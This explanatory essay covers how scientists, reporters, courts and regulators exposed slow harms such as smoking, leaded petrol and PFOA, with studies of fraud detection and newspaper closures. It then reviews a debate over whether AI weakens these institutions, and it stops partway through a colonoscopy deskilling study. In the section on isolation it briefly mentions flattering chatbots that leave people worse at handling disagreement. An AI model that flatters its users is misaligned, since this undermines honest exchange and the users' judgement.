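# Scientists, journalists and courts as detectors of slow harms in an age of AI

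## How were slow, widespread harms exposed before AI?

Cigarettes, leaded petrol and some industrial chemicals injured very many people during the twentieth century, but so slowly that few of the injured could have identified the cause. To the extent that societies corrected these harms, they did so through independent science, the press, the courts and government regulators. All four are *watchdog institutions*, meaning bodies that can find, prove or publicise a harm and are outside the party causing it. Researchers, reporters, lawyers and officials now do a growing share of their work with artificial intelligence (AI). Whether AI makes them better or worse at catching such harms depends on how they caught them before.

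A harm is *diffuse* when it falls thinly on many people, so that no single victim can easily see or prove it. It has a *slow onset* when it appears years after the exposure that causes it. Many harms are both, which gives everyone a reason to wait. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of histories of hazards such as asbestos and radiation, says that the cost of prevention is tangible, clearly allocated and often short-term, while the harm from doing nothing is vaguer, falls on nobody in particular and usually comes later. For example, a factory manager can get a quote for a filter, but nobody can bill the factory for a slightly higher rate of kidney cancer thirty years later.

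Correcting such a harm takes six steps, the *steps of correction*: people have to notice that something is wrong, measure its extent, attribute it to a cause, publicise the finding, prove it and compel a remedy. A scientist who attributes a disease to a cause has to convince other scientists, while a plaintiff or a regulator has to prove it to a judge over the objections of a well-funded opponent. The steps do not always come in this order. With lead, the rule came before some of the best measurements, and with the chemical PFOA, a court settlement set up the scientific research.

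### Smoking

The first sign of harm came from death certificates. Doll and Hill's *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (1950) reported that recorded deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, far out of proportion to the growth or ageing of the population. Some specialists thought doctors had become better at recognising the disease, but the statistician Percy Stocks pointed out that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic equipment. If the rise was at least partly real, the two main suspected causes were tobacco and polluted air (from car exhaust, tarred roads, gasworks and coal fires). Both had increased over the same decades, so national trends could not separate their effects.

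Telling them apart takes a *comparison group* of people with less or no exposure to the suspected cause. The ideal study, according to the British Medical Journal's editorial *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), would compare lung cancer rates among non-smokers and light, moderate and heavy smokers. Such a study needs a great many people and many years. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, who worked with Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, used a quicker design, the case-control study, which starts from people who already have the disease and looks back at their habits. Twenty London hospitals notified them of cancer patients, and four almoners (hospital social workers) asked each patient about their lifetime smoking habits. For each lung cancer patient, the almoners also interviewed a patient without cancer who was of the same sex, about the same age, and in the same hospital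 at about the same time, which gave 709 pairs.

Of the 649 men with lung cancer, 2 (0.3 per cent) were non-smokers, compared with 27 (4.2 per cent) of the 649 men without cancer. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of the cancer patients smoked the equivalent of 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others. The gap between 0.3 and 4.2 per cent was much too large to be due to chance, but it looks small because hardly any London man of that generation had avoided tobacco. If the last few non-smokers had taken up cigarettes, the deaths would have continued, but the only comparison left would have been between light and heavy smokers.

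The almoners usually knew who had cancer, and might have pressed those patients harder about their smoking. To check for this bias, Doll and Hill looked at 209 people whom the almoners had interviewed in the mistaken belief that they had lung cancer. If the interviewers' expectations had affected the answers, these people's reported smoking would have resembled that of the cancer patients. Instead, it matched that of the other patients without lung cancer. Doll and Hill also considered explanations other than causation. Cancer could not have made people smoke, because the smoking came first, and they could think of no common cause that would lead someone to take up smoking and then to develop a tumour 20 to 50 years later. They called smoking "an important factor" in producing the disease. On assumptions they admitted were speculative, they estimated that people over 45 who smoked 25 or more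 cigarettes a day had about fifty times the risk of non-smokers.

In 1954 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published results from a cohort study, which records people's habits and then follows those people over time. They asked male British doctors how much they smoked, then counted the deaths, and found that smokers died at a higher rate. According to the Health Foundation, a British charity, the study also concluded that pollution did not explain lung cancer. Doll later wrote that the same cohort revealed many other harmful effects of smoking, which a study of cancer patients could hardly have done.

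By the mid-1950s independent scientists had measured the harm and linked it to smoking, but smoking rates barely changed until the early 1970s. In American polls cited by Luff (2015), the share of adults who had smoked in the past week stayed between 40 and 45 per cent from 1945 to the early 1970s, then gradually fell to 20 per cent in 2012. Epidemiology could not show what the manufacturers knew, and they continued to dispute the link in public.

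Evidence of what tobacco companies knew came out in the 1990s. The Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation accused a paralegal of stealing confidential papers, and a report of the U.S. Surgeon General cites the resulting suit as an example of companies using litigation to hold back damaging information. Members of Congress obtained some of the papers anyway. The papers showed that manufacturers knew tobacco was addictive and carcinogenic and had concealed the evidence for decades. In June 1997 Representative Henry Waxman released a report, *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Tobacco Industry Crimes or Fraud*, which used the files of another company, Liggett & Myers, to describe how the industry's lawyers had helped to hide health information.

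Meanwhile, American states were suing tobacco companies to recover the costs of smoking. *Discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which a court can order each side to hand over documents and testimony, put millions of pages of company files on the public record. The states settled in 1998, and Luff expects the settlement to cost the industry more than $200 billion.

### Leaded petrol

The warning about leaded petrol came before it was widely used. General Motors planned to add tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines knocking, and in 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger in busy streets. When the Surgeon General wrote to the company, its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that it had given the question serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee recount this in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind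 give way'*, a chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of late lessons, from 2013. Herbert Needleman was among the scientists the industry attacked, so the chapter is partly a participant's account, though its figures for lead in blood come largely from public health agencies.

The press at first reported the dangers of leaded petrol well. In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, after hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Reporters from The New York Times uncovered more than 300 cases of lead poisoning at a DuPont plant, though they complained that the companies and hospitals told them little. New York State banned the sale of leaded petrol. Violent symptoms like those of the factory workers make headlines, but the danger to the public was more gradual. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson described it accurately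 at a conference that the Surgeon General called in May 1925. He said conditions would worsen "so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger.

The conference lasted less than seven hours. A committee of scientists then spent seven months examining 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but urged the government to keep investigating because longer exposure might lead to different findings. The government did not do so, and for the next forty years General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, paid for all the research on it.

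The dominant authority of that period was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who ran a laboratory that the industry had founded. Kehoe compared workers who handled the additive with workers in other jobs at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and could not be very harmful. But the workers he treated as unexposed had been breathing the fumes too. When critics objected, he tested people in a remote farming village outside Mexico City, found lead in them as well, and drew the same conclusion.

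The correction came from someone outside the field, Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. He had dated the Earth at 4.5 billion years, and to do so he had to keep stray lead out of his samples. He found lead contamination everywhere and began to ask where it came from. From deep-sea tuna, ancient mummies and dated layers of Greenland ice, he and his colleagues worked out that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. The distant past served as the comparison group because no living population could. In a 1965 paper, Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones.

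Representatives of Ethyl visited him and offered research money, which he saw as an attempt to buy him. After he refused, the Public Health Service let a long-standing contract with him lapse, the American Petroleum Institute ended another, and trustees of his university asked his department chairman to fire him.

Public funding for lead research returned in the 1970s. Needleman used it to measure the lead in milk teeth from more than 2,000 children, and in 1979 he reported that those with more lead scored about five IQ points lower on average. The lead industry called the difference small. The harm was diffuse, so no parent could have noticed it in one child, but across a population a shift of that size roughly doubles the number of people with severe disability and halves the number who are exceptionally gifted. The industry eventually attacked Needleman's character as well.

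By the time he published, the United States was already removing lead from petrol. General Motors had announced in 1970 that it would fit catalytic converters to meet the new Clean Air Act, and lead ruins the platinum in them. The Oxford Lead Symposium regards the converters, rather than health, as the main political driver of the change in the United States. Officials at the Environmental Protection Agency also wanted a health rule, in case somebody invented a converter that could tolerate lead, and they issued one in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won. In 1976 an appeals court reversed that ruling, holding that the agency could act before the harm occurred and could consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources.

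The phase-out of leaded petrol also served as an experiment. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The average child's blood lead fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995. In Britain, an official commission recommended a move to unleaded petrol in April 1983. Ministers accepted within half an hour, with an election coming and the campaign group CLEAR campaigning loudly. Leaded petrol nevertheless remained on sale in Britain until 2000, as the Oxford Lead Symposium notes.

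### PFOA in West Virginia

DuPont used a chemical called PFOA, or C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The company emitted it for six decades, according to Shapira and Zingales's *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (2026). It also dumped more than 7,000 tons of C8 sludge in a landfill. The chemical leached into streams and, the reporter Brittany Patterson writes, killed nearby livestock in the late 1990s. Dead cattle are much easier to notice than a raised rate of disease among people who drink the water. One farmer, Wilbur Tennant, sued.

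His case and the ones that followed opened DuPont's files. Shapira and Zingales have put papers from those files online, including a memo of a 1984 meeting, results of drinking-water tests, a memo on a study of birth defects in rats, and a pregnancy questionnaire with test results. They think the documents rule out ignorance and suggest that DuPont made a rational decision, because polluting made sense for the company given the likely odds of detection, even if preventing the pollution would have cost less than the damage to people's health.

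Documents of this kind can prove what managers knew, but nobody had carried out a study large enough to establish what C8 had done to the people who drank it. The residents' class action (a single suit on behalf of everyone affected) led to such a study. In February 2005 a West Virginia court approved a settlement that created the C8 Science Panel, a group of three epidemiologists, to decide which diseases had a probable link to the chemical. EWG, an environmental campaign group, says the panel analysed data from nearly 70,000 people in six water districts. The Vermont Department of Health's *C8 Health Project Summary* reports that the residents' blood contained an average of 83 micrograms of PFOA per litre, compared with 2 to 5 in the American population as a whole.

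In April 2012 the C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Cancer* (2012) found a probable link between C8 and testicular and kidney cancer, but none with the other cancers the panel had considered. By October the list of probable links also included thyroid disease, high blood pressure in pregnancy and high cholesterol, Claims Journal (2012) reported. Class members lost the right to sue over any disease that the panel had not linked to C8, as the West Virginia Record's *Science panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* explains. DuPont planned to stop making and using the chemical by 2015, and in February 2017 it settled further C8 litigation for about $670 million.

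Regulators existed throughout, and Shapira and Zingales blame their failure on a badly designed statute and on staff moving between the agencies and the chemical companies. Reputation failed to restrain DuPont because chemical companies controlled most of the information and could manufacture doubt about the rest. The threat of damages did little to deter pollution because companies would pay only decades after deciding to pollute.

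### What each institution could supply

That failure of regulation fits the argument of *When All Else Fails* (Wagner, 2006) that lawsuits are sometimes better than regulators at keeping products safe, contrary to the usual view among legal scholars. This holds at least where manufacturers conceal the information needed to judge a product, and in those cases litigation may be the only thing that works. The PFOA files illustrate why. An agency relies heavily on what companies submit and on what it can afford to test. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand internal memos and question their authors under oath, and the prospect of damages makes the search worth paying for.

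Litigation is an expensive way to expose harms. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) calculate that getting one dollar to the victim of a product accident costs more than a dollar in legal expenses on average, and they judge product liability often unwarranted, especially where market forces and regulation are relatively strong. They disagree with Wagner less than it seems, because buyers and regulators can only respond to dangers they know about, and her argument concerns products whose makers do not disclose the danger. Polinsky and Shavell may well be right about a toaster that catches fire, but it is hard to see what other than litigation would have opened the files on C8.

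Discovery can only produce what somebody wrote down, so a company that never runs the experiment has no results to hand over. Midgley was in that position in 1922. An earlier article by Wagner, *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, takes its title from this problem. If plaintiffs must prove that a product caused their illness, its maker may be safer not finding out. Records that are handed over may still be kept from the public. *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), a Reuters investigation published in Claims Journal, described how corporate lawyers won broad confidentiality for such records. Judges and court staff, who were struggling with the volume of litigation, readily supported them.

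Even an open court file changes little if nobody reads it. Shapira's *Law as Source* (2018) found that legal documents played a crucial role in more than half of the Pulitzer Prize winners for investigative reporting from 1995 to 2015. His leading example is the Boston Globe's investigation of sexual abuse by Catholic priests. The reporters spotted the pattern by counting lawsuits against individual priests, and found the cover-up in Church papers attached to court filings. Shapira thinks that without the reporters, the courts would probably have kept settling and sealing one case after another. Reporters also depend on courts, because they can cite a court record with much less fear of a libel suit than a confidential tip.

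Regulators could bind everyone at once, which a verdict or a news story could not. The American lead rule protected children whose parents had never heard of Patterson, while the C8 settlement of 2005 covered one company and the people around one plant. The same power can also do harm. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

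Independent scientists supplied the comparison groups, and the case of lead shows why their independence mattered. A watchdog has *independence of interest* when it does not depend on the party it watches for money, data or permission. Kehoe was a scientist with a laboratory and decades of data, but he lacked this independence, and he spent much of his career comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. It would be unfair to blame this entirely on his funding, but the funding did ensure that hardly anyone else had the means to correct him.

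### How long it took

The European Environment Agency asked that each of its case studies give dates for the first credible scientific warning of harm and for the main actions, or failures to act, that followed. The three cases here have roughly the following timelines.

| Harm | Early warning | Later action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Doll and Hill's study, 1950 | Adult smoking in the US starts to fall, early 1970s; states' settlement, 1998 | about 20 years; 48 years |
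| Leaded petrol | Surgeon General's conference, 1925 | US rule limiting lead, 1973; US phase-out complete, 1995 | 48 years; 70 years |
| PFOA | DuPont meeting memo, 1984 | Class settlement, 2005; DuPont's date for ending use, 2015 | 21 years; 31 years |

All of these dates are open to argument. A small German study had already implicated cigarettes in 1939. The PFOA warning was internal to DuPont, so for much of those 31 years nobody outside the company could have acted on it, and the delay in the table largely measures how long the secret was kept. The delays are not unusually long compared with those in the European Environment Agency's collection, where the first warnings about radiation date from 1896 and about asbestos from 1898. Its editors concluded that authorities had clearly ignored even "loud and late" warnings. Slow-onset harms also continue after the remedy, since people exposed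 in the last year before it may fall ill decades later, and lead from exhausts is still in the soil.

### The harms nobody caught

These cases include only harms that someone noticed, so they can't show what fraction of slow harms societies catch. The average delay before harms were corrected is also misleading, because it leaves out any that began in, say, 1925 and are still going, which would have the longest delays. A collection of vindicated warnings is biased in the other direction, since it omits false alarms and so makes early warnings look more reliable than they were at the time. The European Environment Agency cautioned contributors to its report against judging past decisions with the luxury of hindsight.

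Luck also played a large part in the cases that were corrected. Doll and Hill still had 27 non-smoking men to count. PFOA was in the blood of the whole American population, and the problem was exposed because one valley had levels many times higher and a landfill lay next to some cows. In Europe, British campaigning over children's health coincided with German alarm about dying forests, which led to demands for catalytic converters, and these needed unleaded fuel. The policy analyst Nigel Haigh, writing in Needleman and Gee's chapter, calls that coincidence "pure chance" and wonders what would have happened if someone had invented a converter that lead did not damage.

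Society found the harms of cigarettes and lead by trial and error and then acted on them, and American children now have far less lead in their blood than their grandparents had. But establishing those harms took decades, and it took a publicly funded statistics unit, a geochemist who could keep working after losing two contracts, and a court with the power to open a company's files. Citing these successes as a reason for calm about new technologies, as people often do, therefore assumes that institutions of this kind exist and do their jobs. Researchers have measured how much difference such institutions make in places that lost one. It is less certain that they will keep doing their jobs now that AI is entering all of them at once and may itself cause the next slow harm they have to find.

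## How much difference do independent watchdogs make?

We can't measure how much longer leaded petrol would have stayed on sale without Clair Patterson. Economists have better data on fraud and other law-breaking by companies, because lawsuits and fines provide hundreds of cases to compare. Some have traced who exposed each fraud. Others have studied how companies and financial advisers behaved after a newspaper closed, which comes closer to measuring a watchdog's effect.

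### Who reveals a fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, reasoning that lawyers sue after almost any sharp fall in a share price and so would rarely miss a serious fraud. They kept only companies with assets of at least $750 million, and excluded cases that a judge had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 cases. The companies settled without a verdict, so some of these alleged frauds may have been gross negligence or plain mistakes.

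Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles on each case to work out who had started the events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person who became famous for it. They credited the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not to Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have reason to hide their part, so the researchers credited short sellers with any case in which bets against the company had risen abnormally in the three months before the news broke. The company's own managers or directors revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, and others revealed the remaining 152.

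| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases | Share weighted by fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
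| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

No single detector dominates. The SEC, which exists partly to protect investors from fraud, revealed ten cases. Reporters revealed twice as many, and these tended to be the biggest. Dyck and colleagues concluded that a country could not reach American levels of detection just by copying the SEC or the shareholder lawsuit, because the system depends on many kinds of people who complement each other. That variety is only useful if the detectors do not all overlook the same frauds.

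In an earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's 2007 working paper, employees detected 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators 16, the media and auditors 14 each, and the SEC 6. It covered 230 cases, according to a 2007 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The later version left out 14 cases in which managers could not have known that their optimistic statements would prove wrong. That probably explains part of the difference, and changes in how the researchers assigned cases to detectors may explain the rest. The later figures are better to quote, although no detector reaches 20 per cent in either version.

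Employees head the list partly because they come across evidence in their work, while outsiders have to look for it. Financial rewards also matter. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15 to 30 per cent of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Otherwise, employees generally lost more than they gained by speaking up. Of those who gave their names, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, forced them out or changed their responsibilities. Half of the 16 auditors who exposed a client lost the account, compared with about 15 per cent of auditors whose client was exposed by another outsider. Auditors have excellent access to a company's books, but their interests are not independent of the company's because it pays them.

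These shares do not measure how much fraud would have stayed hidden without a given watchdog. If reporters had missed their 20 cases, an analyst might have found some of them a month later. The shares also count only whoever noticed the fraud first, so they understate how useful courts are. Law firms revealed five cases, but courts did most of their work on tobacco and PFOA later, when somebody had to prove the harm and compel a remedy.

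The results also depend on which companies are studied. The company itself was the source in about a third of these cases, but in 71 per cent of a sample of mostly smaller companies that the SEC had sanctioned, according to the study's internet appendix (2010). Outsiders may matter most at large companies, which more people watch.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

A better test is to see what changes when a watchdog disappears. In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) studied 33 closures of American daily papers between 2003 and 2015. They used a database of penalties of at least $5,000 from more than 40 federal agencies, covering workplace safety, pollution, wages, fraud and much else. They measured how violations changed at 1,357 factories, shops and other sites in the affected counties from the three years before a closure to the three years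 after. They then subtracted the change at sites elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession or a federal crackdown.

After a closure, violations rose by 1.1 per cent and penalties by 15.2 per cent relative to the other sites. Heese and colleagues took the gap between the two figures as a sign that the violations had become more serious, but it may come from their method of measurement. They added one to each number before taking its logarithm, because most sites have no violations in most years and zero has no logarithm. On that scale, going from no violations to one is a step of 0.69, while going from no penalty to a typical penalty of $15,000 is a step of 9.6, about 14 times as large. The estimated effect on penalties is also about 14 times the effect on violations,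 so both results are consistent with a single change, roughly 1.5 extra violations a year for every hundred sites. Only 5 to 10 sites in a hundred have a violation in a given year, so the proportional increase in violations would be much larger than 1.1 per cent.

Economic decline could both close a town's newspaper and cause its factories to deteriorate, so Heese and colleagues accounted for local unemployment and the size of the workforce, and compared counties within the same state and year. Violations rose mainly at sites belonging to large companies and to companies that local papers had often written about, whereas economic decline should have affected obscure companies too. The rise was also concentrated in counties that had only one paper. Sites in the affected counties had shown no unusual trend before the closures, and when the researchers assigned closure dates at random, the increase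 disappeared.

The remaining test is weaker evidence than the comparison between well-known and obscure companies in the same county. It uses the spread of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website that took revenue from local papers. That spread was presumably unrelated to how local factories behaved, so local decline should not have influenced the newspaper closures that Craigslist caused. Violations rose after those closures too, but Craigslist's arrival barely predicted closures. The usual measure of an instrument's strength is about 3.4 here, and economists generally want at least 10.

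These figures cover only violations that an agency detected. If newspapers had been tipping off inspectors, their closure should have reduced the number detected, so the true rise in law-breaking may be larger than the measured one. Heese told Nieman Reports that the figure was very conservative, partly because it leaves out private companies. The true rise could also be smaller, since a paper that depends on local advertisers might have helped to keep misconduct quiet. Heese and colleagues found no significant change in workplace safety inspections after closures, which makes it less likely that the measured rise came from agencies looking harder.

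Financial advisers responded similarly. Li, Peng and Zhang (2025), in *When Spotlights Fade*, followed 946,717 American advisers through 247 newspaper closures between 2011 and 2017. In an average year, 0.72 per cent of advisers had a recorded case of misconduct, such as a settled customer complaint or a dismissal after allegations. After a closure, about 1.4 more advisers in every thousand did, an increase of 19.28 per cent relative to that average. Li and colleagues compared each adviser's record before and after, and allowed for yearly changes at each brokerage firm, so a general decline in standards at one firm would not explain the result. The increase was larger in counties with more elderly people and more people with little education. Advisers also became less likely to lose their jobs over misconduct, which supports the idea that local coverage had deterred them by making the consequences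 more severe.

These records have the same detection problem. Li and colleagues compared types of misconduct and counties where detection was more or less likely, and concluded that misconduct itself had increased. Other researchers also found an increase in a smaller study of 19 closures.

National papers can matter locally too. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* reports that companies around Boston became more likely to misstate their accounts after the Wall Street Journal closed its bureau there in 2009, and that material misstatements drove the increase. After the New York Times opened a bureau in Nashville in 2020, local companies made fewer misstatements, though the decline was only in immaterial ones. One bureau in each city is weak evidence, since anything else that happened to Boston companies after the financial crisis could have affected their accounts. The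 Journal also kept covering Boston after the closure, with its Money and Investing team taking over coverage of the city's mutual fund industry, according to the local radio station WBUR (2009).

In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, a study of corporate social responsibility, journalists said that national papers, analysts and rating agencies partly replace the oversight that local papers provided. The increases in misconduct already reflect any such replacement.

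### From fraud to diffuse harm

Almost every case in these studies began with a rule that someone had allegedly broken. Selling cigarettes in 1950 broke no comparable rule, so a database of violations would not have included the thousands of deaths from lung cancer. A reporter who suspects a company of inflating its profits can compare its accounts with accounting standards and ask who signed them. When a harm is diffuse, someone may first have to show that it exists, and the cause may be a whole industry acting legally.

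The people who expose fraud are also poorly placed to notice a slow illness. A worker in a cigarette factory in 1930 had little to reveal, because the evidence was in death certificates, although some DuPont employees could have revealed what the company knew about PFOA. Short sellers and analysts, who found 28 per cent of the frauds that outsiders exposed, had little reason to look for a disease that might not affect a share price for thirty years. Scientists did most to establish the harms of smoking and lead, but they hardly appear in the fraud data, where Dyck and colleagues counted academic publications as media.

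Fraud also comes out faster than slow harms do. Dyck and colleagues report that the median alleged fraud exposed by outsiders had lasted 1.2 years. The delays for smoking, lead and PFOA ran to decades. Newspapers seem to deter misconduct because managers and advisers fear being exposed soon. That fear should be weaker when the illness will appear after the manager has retired. Local papers also have reasons to treat the largest employer in town leniently. Heese and colleagues cite the DuPont case as an example of a local press reluctant to criticise a company whose advertising and money it needed.

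One of their results comes close to measuring a diffuse harm. At 862 sites that report their toxic releases to the Environmental Protection Agency, releases rose by about 18.3 per cent after a newspaper closed. Releases can be legal, so this figure does not depend on inspectors catching violations. It does depend on companies reporting honestly, and it does not show whether anyone became ill. Still, it suggests that local papers curb some pollution as well as paperwork offences and unsafe machinery.

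Applying the 15 or 19 per cent figures to harms like lead would be wrong, because losing a watchdog could have a smaller or a much larger effect there. It could be smaller because journalists without scientists to quote may never notice the problem. It could be much larger because fewer other people are looking. When a newspaper closes, employees, short sellers and auditors can still expose a fraud, but for forty years hardly anyone could correct Robert Kehoe on lead.

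Even for fraud, the known cases are a minority. After the Enron scandal its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, and Andersen's other clients came under intense scrutiny from new auditors, reporters and investors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. If, for example, ordinary scrutiny exposes fraud at one company in a hundred and intense scrutiny exposes it at three in a hundred similar companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of fraud, since even intense scrutiny may miss some. The method assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and the evidence from before the scandal supports that. Their best estimate was about a third, though it varied with the definition of fraud, and they calculated that about 10 per cent of large listed companies commit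 securities fraud each year.

To make a similar estimate for diffuse harms, we would need a group of chemicals or products that researchers suddenly began studying much more closely than others, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. The C8 Science Panel studied one chemical that closely, but only because a lawsuit had already singled it out, so we cannot use its findings to estimate how many other chemicals would look as bad under the same scrutiny.

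## Why do some expect AI to weaken these institutions and others expect it to strengthen them?

We can't infer AI's effect on these institutions from studies of newspaper closures. When a local paper closes, the courts, universities and agencies around it carry on much as before, but AI is changing the work of all of them at once. Scholars have instead reasoned from how AI and institutions work, and they have reached nearly opposite conclusions.

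### The case that AI destroys institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from each other. They call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions", and kept that phrase when they revised the article in June 2026. Their argument is about AI used as its makers intended, rather than misuse or malfunction. They define an institution as the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations like courts and hospitals put into practice. Under this definition, a university could publish more papers than ever while the norms behind its work decayed.

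In their argument about expertise, Hartzog and Silbey conclude that an institution loses whether AI gives good answers or bad ones. When the answers are good, managers save money by replacing people with AI. The remaining staff practise less, and employees stop passing their know-how on to the next. When the answers are bad, someone has to spend time finding and fixing the errors, or they spread.

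They also say that AI can only work from existing data and rarely produces original ideas. The point about originality is out of date, but the dependence on existing data still matters for detecting slow harms. Before 1950, for example, reasoning about published papers could not have established how much London's lung cancer patients smoked, because someone first had to go to the hospitals and ask them.

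Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI makes decisions worse because software hides the rules that people used to apply and argue about. If an insurer's AI filter rejects a medical bill, the patient may learn only that the treatment now costs more. People in a hierarchy can also refuse to go along with a decision, whereas Hartzog and Silbey argue that an AI system has nothing at stake and no standing to object. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who chose not to report an apparent American missile launch, which turned out to be a system error. Such refusals matter for detecting harms because employees exposed more corporate frauds than any other group in the study by Dyck and colleagues.

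The argument about isolation is the weakest of the three. Hartzog and Silbey expect people who deal with flattering chatbots to become worse at handling disagreement, which institutions need in order to adapt. Their evidence is a survey about "workslop", AI-made work that creates more work for whoever receives it. Among the recipients, 54 per cent came to see the sender as less creative and 42 per cent as less trustworthy. But people also resent colleagues who hand them bad work made without AI, and the survey does not establish that good AI-made work would isolate colleagues from each other.

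In law, Hartzog and Silbey imagine a tax office that demands $100,000 and cannot explain how its AI system arrived at the figure. Nobody can hold the office to account for its reasons or predict whether it would treat a similar person the same way. Judges who rely on AI for sentencing would face a further problem, because categories such as "takes responsibility" need human judgement. These examples concern the power to tax and punish more than the kind of fact-finding that opened DuPont's files.

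The two professors expect university students to learn less because they let AI do the thinking, and academic work to drift towards the average. They also expect researchers to favour questions with numerical answers, and students to lose faith in teachers who use AI. The preference for numbers might do little damage to the study of slow harms, since the best evidence on smoking and lead was numerical. A drift towards the average would be more serious. Clair Patterson's work on lead mattered because it contradicted what nearly every specialist believed.

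They argue that machine-made text harms journalism because it competes with reporting for attention and takes far more effort to refute than to produce. Good reporters also risk angering powerful people, but AI systems "cannot be brave". AI companies are among the powerful organisations that the press is meant to watch, so a newsroom that relies on their products could lose some of its independence from them.

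### Worse than what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. In the abstract of his reply, reprinted in the Indisputably blog post *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he says they seem to have in mind institutions as they ought to function, and real ones fall well short of that. For example, a person who cannot afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and none. Perlman disclosed that an AI model helped him draft the reply, and Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell in April 2026, says that donors and competition push law school deans to embrace AI.

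The history of slow harms supports Perlman up to a point. Institutions staffed entirely by people took nearly half a century to limit the lead in American petrol, and a modest improvement on that record would save many lives. But correcting these harms depended heavily on a few unusually independent people, and AI could improve the average scientist's work while making independent people rarer.

Horwitz thinks the question of a baseline is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey care about the norms that hold an institution together as well as what it produces. He doubts their account of cause and effect, because the loss of respect for hierarchy and professional roles that they blame on AI was well under way before it. In 2020, for instance, reporters at the New York Times publicly attacked the editor of the opinion pages, a separate part of the paper, and the publisher later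 fired him. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already on fire. If he is right, anyone who simply compares institutions before and after AI will blame it for some decline that would have happened anyway.

The psychologist Gary Marcus admires Hartzog and Silbey's article, but in *How Generative AI is destroying society* he wants its title to say "generative AI", meaning systems that produce text or images, because the critique concerns current approaches. Hartzog and Silbey define AI more broadly, to include systems that predict or decide. Some of their examples, such as algorithms for setting bail, are these older kinds of system.

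One of their footnotes also weakens the claim that the damage is inevitable. Commercial legal databases once offered law schools cheap access if they trained students on the companies' platforms. Universities responded by building free public databases of the law. This took money and organisation, but it shows that an institution can refuse the terms on which a technology is offered.

### Do professionals lose their skills?

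The claim about expertise is the easiest of these to test. Hartzog and Silbey rely on a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported thinking less hard when they used generative AI. People are poor judges of their own skill, so a better test would measure how well professionals work when the AI is turned off.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths on the video. From then on, the date of an examination determined, at random, whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before AI arrived with those from the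 three months after.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 145 of 648 patients examined without it, or 22.4 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

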